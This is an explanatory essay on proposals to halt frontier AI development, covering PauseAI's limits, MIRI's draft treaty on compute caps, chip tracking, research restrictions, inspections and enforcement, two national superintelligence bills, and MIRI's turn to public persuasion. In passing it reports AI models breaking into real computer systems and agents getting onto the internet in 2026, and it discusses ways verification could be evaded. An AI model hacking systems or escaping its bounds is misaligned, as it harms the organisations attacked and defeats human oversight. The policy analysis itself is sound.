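PauseAI would forbid training a general model that has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4, unless its developers can guarantee that it is safe. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would also have to approve new training runs above a much smaller size, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. That would include models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters.

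The three conditions can give different results for the same model. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download. Both took less computation than PauseAI's limit and have fewer than a trillion parameters, yet they outperform the original GPT-4 on most tests. Only the condition about expected ability would have prohibited them, and applying it requires developers to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, which nobody can do reliably.

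A threshold tied to one model also becomes outdated. PauseAI could avoid this by prohibiting only the most powerful general systems at any given time. But companies behind the frontier could then keep training until they reached it, and someone would have to decide regularly where the frontier was.

MIRI's draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Retraining DeepSeek-R1 from scratch would take four times the permitted compute, but people could keep using existing copies.

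The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of old models, which is about 2% of the computation originally used to train gpt-oss-120B. The lower limit makes sense because a little extra training can give a strong model abilities that a new model would need a far larger training run to gain. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that developers can't get around the limits by training with less precise numbers, which makes each operation less demanding.

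The limits depend on how much computing power people may own without inspection, which the draft caps at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running nonstop at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit on new models. Secretly training a large new model on one permitted cluster would therefore be impractically slow. But the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training, in about ten weeks. That limit would be much easier to break unnoticed, and the models most worth training further are already on private computers around the world.

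Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that would need more study, and they expect that developers will be able to train better models within any given limit as methods improve.

### Restrictions on research

Those improvements are why MIRI also wants to restrict research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to hold models at the same level. By then, a training run too small for anyone to monitor could produce a model that today would require a prohibited run. Eventually consumer computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

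Steady algorithmic progress would give warning that limits on training computation were failing, but a sudden discovery might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs few specialised chips, and the limits would do little to stop it.

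The draft's definition of the methods used to build frontier models covers network designs, training algorithms, ways of selecting or generating data, and techniques for spreading a training run across many chips. It leaves out methods that do not change a trained model, such as better prompts. In monitored training runs, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. The agreement would also restrict research that could defeat checks on countries' compliance.

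Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the damage to research outside AI negligible, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted work. Damage within AI would be harder to contain, because a better training algorithm helps both a program that reads cancer scans and one that writes software, and a researcher often cannot know in advance which will benefit more.

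PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of algorithms that make training or running models much more efficient, with methods like those governments use against illegal pornography, and possibly limiting advances in chips too. Limits on publication would slow the spread of a discovery, but the company that made it could still use it privately.

### Lists of dangerous abilities

ControlAI's draft bill would ban certain AI abilities and research, and it sets no limit in FLOP. It would monitor computing power by having large suppliers keep records of their customers. The bill names four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money or credit, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction of the important steps. Ministers could add to the list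 with parliament's approval.

Under the draft, a developer would commit an offence by trying to build a superintelligence or by recklessly disregarding the risk of building one. Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If the improvement was unintentional, courts would presume that a substantial risk had existed. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer had failed to consider the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would not have. Having beneficial aims or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence to a charge of intentional development.

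The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the models involved to be destroyed. The draft binds the British government as well as companies. It applies when a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. A London laboratory therefore could not escape it by renting data centres abroad, but a Californian company could continue training at home. The draft would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban to cover such companies.

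The American bill goes further, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six, the first of which is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these characteristics, and the ban on deployment would include use inside a company. Reckless violations, as well as intentional ones, could bring up to 20 years in prison. In their summary, the sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the forced dissolution of a company.

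On the day Sobel presented his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The American bill would need to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Whether the bills would outlaw today's AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the American bill would make companies criminals for the AI they already have. It cites a press release in which the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said that today's models can "hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the bill's list. It also cites METR's estimate in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason concedes that it is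 debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill's ban on automating research has no such qualification.

The bill's wording supports the charge. The break-ins of 2026 leave little doubt that existing models can hack into real systems, and Axios noted that Sanders's announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, so the sponsors had current models in mind. The ban on possession widens the problem because, read literally, it could cover a university or a hobbyist with a downloaded copy of a capable model.

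The sponsors may have intended something milder. In their summary, the new department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", such as unauthorised cyberattacks, which suggests that a developer could keep a model after repairing it. But people who face 20 years in prison need to be able to tell from the law itself whether they are breaking it, and the phrase "could lead to" makes that very hard.

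Reason also complains that the bill punishes systems for what they might do, not for harm they have done. This is true of every proposal for an early halt. The bill is better judged by how closely the traits it forbids correspond to the danger, and by how well a developer can know in advance that a model will have them.

ControlAI's draft handles today's models better because it bans work that improves a precursor skill, not possession of a system that has one. Claude Mythos 5, which broke into a security company's database in 2026, could remain in use. Developing its successor in Britain would risk violating the ban, since a model that writes software better will usually be better at breaking into it. A security company that trained a model to find weaknesses so that clients could fix them would run the same risk, and could not use its good purpose as a defence.

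ControlAI tried to deal with this by having ministers prescribe precautions. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the dangerous skills in training, and identify other abilities likely to carry over into them. The precautions would have to be proportionate to the risk, and ministers would review the reasoning behind them at least every six months. Compliance would help a developer accused of recklessness. But nobody has shown that a company can make a general model much more capable without also improving its hacking ability. If that proves impossible, the law would stop general models from improving at all, in effect pausing frontier development.

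The British draft is also more precise about automated research. It would cover an AI that carries out a substantial part of the research and determines or materially influences its aims or methods, without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. A programmer who asked an AI to write the code for an experiment she had designed would probably not be covered, but a laboratory whose agents chose and ran their own experiments overnight would be. The weakness is that a company could have someone approve each stage without reading it. In its test for the four skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no matching rule for research.

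A narrower American proposal would need to be just as precise. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought it might attract some Republican support. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the bill he had already introduced. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

Training limits are easier to follow than lists of prohibited abilities, but they track danger less closely. A developer can calculate the FLOP in a run before starting it and so know whether it would be legal, but cannot tell much from that number about how dangerous the model will be. Hacking ability is closer to the actual danger, but developers can measure it only after training, with tests that missed serious faults in 2026. MIRI's draft prioritizes a rule that everyone can follow, even though it will block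 some harmless models. The two bills target the danger itself and leave developers, and later juries, to work out where the line falls.

### What would have to be true before a ban ended

ControlAI's draft sets no expiry date or conditions for lifting its ban, so the ban would last until parliament repealed it. The only time limits are on the minister's emergency powers. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the minister could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no law, and could renew the order.

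The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected to the American ban because it was both permanent and unilateral. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) said he could accept a pause of several years while people developed better ideas about regulation and alignment.

The bill's pause on other advanced AI could end without any progress on alignment, since lifting it depends only on the new department's rules. The head of a cabinet department answers to the president, so an administration that wanted development to resume could write weak rules and lift the pause quickly. The bill's expert advisory board could object, but it can only advise.

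The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in a draft of an earlier bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). It does not specify who would measure consensus or buy-in. Researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely that consensus looks distant. Public buy-in is a separate condition from safety, because voters could reject a superintelligence that scientists had declared harmless. PauseAI similarly requires that any superintelligence be under democratic control. It also asks for a guarantee of safety, which is more than engineers give for bridges.

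Scher and colleagues offer the fullest list of conditions for lifting a halt, though they leave the details open. They want a strong field of alignment research with years of success in solving problems, and established agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want effective controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

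An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide when to lift the restrictions. It could act only by consensus, so either government could keep them in place. The same rule would make them hard to tighten. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions on research, the limits would have to be lowered repeatedly to have the same effect, and any council member could block a lasting reduction.

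MIRI's first condition is also hard to reconcile with its own argument. During a halt, researchers could build their record only on existing models and new ones below the limit, and MIRI holds that success with weak systems is little evidence of success with strong ones. Researchers would therefore also need a theory of why their methods would still work on a superintelligence, and nobody has one. This is why Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would rather have a decades-long agreement that leaders could end early than one that might expire before the problem is solved.

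## How a halt would be verified and enforced

A halt that might last for decades would have to satisfy governments that do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues therefore build their draft agreement around specialised chips, the part of frontier AI that is hardest to hide. Anyone can copy software, but training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, which use a great deal of electricity and come from a handful of factories. Governments would find the chips already in use, track new ones, and check how all of them were being used. Rules on research and on the use of force would cover what the chip controls missed.

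### Finding the chips

When the agreement took effect, every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to report them. Officials would compare the reports with sales records from chip makers and server companies, and question the people who build and maintain data centres. They would also visit places that use unusual amounts of electricity, including aluminium smelters, in case someone had converted one into a data centre. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers.

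Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and be monitored. Smaller clusters would move to monitored sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. With the chips in a few known places, inspectors could watch them more easily, and governments could disable them faster if someone broke the agreement. Earlier treaties began similarly. The naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty of 1922 gave each other lists of their largest warships, and under the START I treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were.

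Governments would start with the largest clusters, because these could break the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a new model soonest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering it | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Hard to tell from other buildings |
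| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

The deadlines come from a timetable in an appendix. The agreement itself gives governments only 120 days to register and gather every cluster above the limit, which looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters.

The last column draws on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the conditional treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and asked how small a cluster could get before each kind of check stopped working. They concluded that finding hidden sites would fail first, while tracking new chips and controlling known sites would still work for small clusters.

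A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look odd on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who rely on public information.

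A state that set out to hide a data centre would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need about four months to complete a training run a hundred times larger than the draft allows.

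Satellites would therefore be of little use in enforcing a limit of 16, which would depend mainly on sales records, informers and owners who obey the law. Other proposals are less strict. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti and his co-authors would require licences for clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents or more, and another proposal starts at about 1,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether data centres hidden on the seabed could be detected, which nobody had seriously investigated before.

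### Tracking new chips and checking how people use them

New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips.

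Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor. Governments could also cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips for a sudden attempt to build superintelligence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, the vehicles that left.

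Taiwan complicates this because China claims the island and few governments recognise it as a state. Taiwan already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites through an agreement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. They also note that China has a growing chip industry, so inspectors would need access there too.

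The agreement would allow monitored sites to run finished models, so inspectors would have to distinguish this from training new ones. With current methods, chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a finished model need to communicate much less. Slow connections between groups of chips would therefore make large training runs very inefficient but still allow ordinary use. Inspectors could also ask an operator to declare what its chips had done, then rerun a sample of that work elsewhere and compare the results.

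Working independently of MIRI, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) arranged such checks in six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Some work inside the chip, some attach to the equipment around it, and some rely on the staff. Anyone cheating would have to get past several at once. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training, which spreads one run across many sites, could offer a way around these checks. Progress in it could make it useful to combine clusters that are too small to monitor.

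Some of the tools for verifying and enforcing a halt already exist, including inspectors, cameras and power switches. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Reliable monitoring built into AI chips does not yet exist, and Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop. The owner of a current chip could probably bypass its security, so inspectors would at first need constant physical access.

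If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule makes the training limit enforceable at known sites with existing technology. But switching chips off would also shut down AI services that Scher and colleagues promise to preserve, and how many would be lost depends largely on whether better monitoring is developed.

### From 16 chips to a home computer

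Suppose inspectors did find every cluster above the limit. The limit would still work only while models trained on smaller clusters were harmless, and better algorithms keep making small clusters more useful. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall as fast as the computation they require, which is threefold a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use:

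limit after t years = 16 ÷ 3^t H100-equivalents

That gives a limit of about 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. MIRI's *Summary* says that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an ordinary PC has between 0.1 and 0.33 H100-equivalents. After four years the limit would therefore apply to home computers.

It could happen sooner. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, reports estimates of the yearly fall ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The limit would reach 0.2 in just under two years at tenfold a year, and in about 13 months at sixtyfold.

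This calculation shows how fast the limit would have to fall to hold abilities at their present level. It does not show that a model trained at home four years from now would be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues chose a starting limit that they think leaves a margin of safety. The PC would also take as long as the 16 chips do today, two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and might not have enough memory. But every year of progress reduces the margin, and nobody knows how large it is.

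If algorithms keep improving, governments will eventually have to choose between inspecting people's homes and giving up the limit. Scher and colleagues propose avoiding this choice by restricting research that makes small clusters more powerful, including work on training methods, distributed training and better AI chips.

The restrictions would not have to work perfectly. If they slowed progress to a tenth of its present speed, the four years would become forty. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that once frontier research became a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law. Progress might not fall in proportion to effort, however, and a single discovery as important as the transformer could use up years of the extra time.

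### Checking on researchers

Inspectors can count chips, but developing a research idea may take very few. Scher cites an earlier MIRI study of the innovations behind two advanced models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as 8.

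A secret team would still want to test its best ideas on a big cluster, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors would be watching the big clusters and reviewing the training code for unpublished methods. But a state with its own hidden data centre could run the large test there.

The other checks depend on people. American and Chinese officials would interview each other's AI researchers, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. They would also track where former frontier researchers worked and place auditors inside companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Governments could also help researchers who lost their jobs, as they did in 1994 by setting up a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

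Scher lists 28 methods, of which interviews, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers could start almost at once. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Other methods, such as software that reads a company's code and reports only violations, need to be developed. In the 2025 talk, Scher described the plan for checking research as a "kitchen sink approach" and was unsure it would work.

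American law might not allow the restrictions either. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violated the right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would raise the same unresolved question for a much larger field.

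### Surveillance and repression

Governments could easily abuse these checks. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices where phones are banned, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that without safeguards, officials could use such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An authoritarian government could accuse a dissident computer scientist of forbidden work, and foreign inspectors might have no way to tell whether the charge was true.

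Scher and colleagues reply that governments already have similar powers. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest joint international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them. Close surveillance would also cover fairly few people, probably tens of thousands at most. The research restrictions would limit surveillance, since the alternative is to monitor everyone who owns a computer.

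That limit might not hold. The agreement would let officials widen the definition of restricted research and monitor smaller clusters if the governments in charge agreed. If secret research continued and the computation needed kept falling, there would be constant pressure to do both. Only those governments' restraint would keep the rules from reaching ordinary users.

Scher and colleagues also reply that the present course risks a worse tyranny by a few people. This assumes that someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners. MIRI's leaders think that very unlikely with present methods, so they see extinction as the main alternative to the agreement, and the comparison with tyranny matters much less to them. It should matter more to people who expect alignment to succeed. But some of those people also expect many companies and countries to have powerful AI, so they have little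 reason to accept new state powers to prevent a concentration of power they do not foresee.

### Two governments in charge

The Executive Council of the United States and China would set policy and the budget, oversee the technical body and appoint its head. Scher and colleagues modelled it on the IAEA's board of governors. The technical body would keep the register of chips, approve training runs, test new models and maintain the list of permitted methods. It would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own checks through their intelligence agencies. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other surveillance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 treaty on missile defences.

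A government that suspected a secret data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that the Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would receive at most 20 such visits a year.

The council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, which is a serious gap in this design. China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no government has ever requested one. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and the other government would still have its satellites and spies, but the two countries whose mutual distrust makes inspections necessary could each avoid the draft's most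 intrusive tool.

### Countries outside the agreement

Even a joint pause by the two governments would last only a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. Scher and colleagues compare their aim with that of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it, yet most people consider the treaty a success because so few countries did. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a halt with four such exceptions would have failed.

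Countries would have practical reasons to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, but by default they would not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Countries that still refused to join would face trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans.

If these measures failed, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to treat force as a last resort, limit harm to civilians wherever practical, and state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

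Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it ever allows a state to strike first. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

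None of those targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear device in 2006, faced sanctions that did not stop its programme. The precedents are therefore a weak guide to how the United States would deal with a secret Chinese data centre, or China with an American one, and a strike in either case could lead to nuclear war.

MIRI replies that states which understood the danger might attack anyway, and that the agreement gives them inspections, a dispute procedure and sanctions to try first. Clear rules should also deter cheating, because everyone would know the consequences. In the talk, Scher added that nobody gains from winning this race, since a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it too. Peter Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be worried enough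 to enforce the rules abroad.

These replies work best when every government shares MIRI's view of superintelligence. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence would see cheating as a way to win, and would see a strike on its data centre as an act of war by a rival. Scher and colleagues want force available against such governments, which are the hardest to deter and the most likely to escalate. The council would review each attack afterwards, but under the consensus rule the United States or China could probably block any finding against itself.

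A member leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable all its larger AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for surrendering equipment. A country determined to race would be unlikely to comply. Stronger safeguards are possible, such as devices that let each government permanently shut down the other's chips, but the draft does not require them.

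### Whether the draft still works in December 2026

In a November 2025 abstract, Scher and colleagues say their proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". The same abstract appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They say the agreement must begin before AI can automate AI research.

The condition matters because many of the checks described above depend on human researchers, whom officials can count, interview and reward for informing. An AI that can do the research needs only chips and electricity. Peter Barnett notes that a model which took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy of a model has been deleted.

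In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. By June 2026 Scher wrote that AI would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect, although people were still important. The doubled rate of improvement that METR estimated for Anthropic's models in November suggests that the effect is already substantial. AI has not fully automated the research, but the draft's condition no longer clearly holds.

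A halt that began now would therefore have to control how people use some finished models as well as how they train new ones. This looks possible at the leading companies, whose strongest models run mostly in large data centres, the easiest sites to find. Many companies already scan users' requests and block dangerous ones, and they could block AI research too. It would be much harder to convince a foreign government that the scanning covered every chip, or that nobody had disguised research as something else. The monitoring would also have to withstand models that can break into real computer systems, as several did in 2026.

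Small clusters are a bigger problem, because inspectors cannot reliably find them and they are large enough to run a finished model. How soon that matters depends on when models that can do useful AI research become available to download. Scher estimates that open-source models are perhaps several months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, models capable of useful AI research could be on private computers during 2027, and controls on large data centres would not cover them.

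This supports MIRI's warning that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce, since one of the draft's own conditions weakened within about a year. It also helps critics who say that a halt is already unenforceable, or soon will be, and that governments should focus on defences against dangerous AI instead. Peter Barnett admits there is no clear point of no return, which makes it hard to prove either side right.

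Barnett proposes measures that would keep a halt possible without starting one. New chips would work only if their location was verified, and governments would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. Export controls would keep chip-making equipment in few countries, and resident inspectors at AI companies could watch for progress in automating research. These steps would cost much less than a halt, and people who want governments to wait for a trigger could support them too. They would not affect models already on private computers.

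## MIRI's turn from research to public persuasion

None of that machinery is useful until governments want a halt, and in 2025 MIRI's researchers judged that neither the United States nor China did. Since 2024 MIRI's first priority has been to change their minds. This was unusual work for an institute that had spent two decades on research and talked mostly to other researchers. MIRI took it on because it had concluded the research would not succeed in time.

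### Why MIRI lost hope in research

By its own account, MIRI concentrated from 2013 on mathematical questions relevant to alignment. In 2017, when trends in AI funding and progress suggested that smarter-than-human systems might come fairly soon, it added a programme that relied more on engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

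MIRI was also pessimistic about alignment research elsewhere. Malo Bourgon, announcing the new priorities in January 2024, wrote that alignment researchers were mostly working on side questions or assuming away the central difficulty. In a statement to a US Senate forum in 2023, Bourgon had said that a solution might take several generations. But when MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median forecast put AGI nine years away. If both estimates are right, hiring more researchers would not produce a solution in time unless AGI were delayed.

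Soares and Yudkowsky go further. They think humanity should not attempt alignment at all until it has enhanced its own intelligence, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and should leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

MIRI had always known that governments could stop AI by agreement, but until 2023 it thought this was even less likely than a technical solution. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 made it more pessimistic about the time left, and politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. At a Senate forum, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the participants for their probability of doomsday, while senators and their staff took notes.

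Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the turn, and Bourgon included her dissent in the announcement. Thiergart thought MIRI was still better at research than at public persuasion. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and she expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from winning strong laws within three years. MIRI did part of what she wanted by starting a technical governance programme in 2024, and she later wrote its study of verification methods with Aaron Scher.

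A commenter on the announcement objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists searched for the ether for decades because they all believed in absolute rest, until Einstein made the problem look simple. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment is unsolvable. But because nobody can schedule a breakthrough like Einstein's, it is a weaker objection to MIRI's decision, which requires only that a solution will probably come too late.

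### The full message

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy, written by its communications manager, that aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Politicians build coalitions through compromise, and MIRI feared this would leave most AI bills too weak to matter. Compromise is a worse problem for MIRI than for most campaigns because MIRI believes that nothing short of a worldwide shutdown will prevent extinction. It concluded that legislators would pass a strong enough law, and enforce it, only if they understood for themselves that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

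MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Since some of them could not check its arguments, MIRI also wanted to reach the advisers they turn to, especially those with national security experience. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. The public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI also meant to keep arguing with technical readers, who were its most committed supporters and best able to find its mistakes.

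Disagreement among experts is the weak point of MIRI's public campaign. A legislator who cannot judge the argument will ask an adviser who can, and if that adviser finds the field divided, they will probably recommend something short of a shutdown.

Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to stay inside the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people are willing to discuss. MIRI refused, saying that other organisations were already making the moderate case and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also thought that audiences could tell when politicians were managing them. Its most important reason was that it wanted the public to support closing down an industry, and people who hear only that AI poses challenges have no reason to do so.

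MIRI accepted that it might lose invitations in the short term. It hoped to keep a reputation for honesty that would be worth more later.

MIRI planned a short book for general readers as the centrepiece, with a new website and a long online reference for readers who wanted more detail. It called this lasting material "rock", and it called interviews and social media posts "wave". Someone might hear of MIRI on a talk show, read the book, and then follow its newsletter. The institute looked idle for a while because most of the effort was going into the lasting material. In December 2024, a member of the communications team replied to a forum post by Roko that the reorganisation was much of the reason 2024 had seemed quiet.

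### What it left to others

MIRI decided not to invest in protests, which it thought other groups did better. It also decided not to try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because there were already too many demands on his time and energy and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

MIRI decided against building demonstrations of frightening abilities because it most fears an AI that nobody can contain, and researchers could not safely demonstrate one. Any safe demonstration must use a weaker system, and viewers can reply that this system did no lasting harm. MIRI argued that by the time someone could demonstrate an uncontainable AI, it would be too late. It still supported other groups that demonstrated the abilities leading up to such an AI.

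The events of 2026 suggest that MIRI underrated those lesser abilities as a means of persuasion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that Anthropic had found hacking skills on par with a nation state's by March, and that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet by May. These events worked much as a demonstration would, though nobody staged them for that purpose. Bourgon himself used Anthropic's Mythos model as an example in a Fox News interview to explain MIRI's broader concerns.

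MIRI has also moved closer to the protesters. In March 2026 it advertised a march in San Francisco at which Soares planned to speak. The organisers asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to pausing if every other major laboratory did the same, a much smaller request than MIRI's own.

### The book

In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares had promised a book of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. In it, he and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. People from very different backgrounds praised the book, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the economist Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general.

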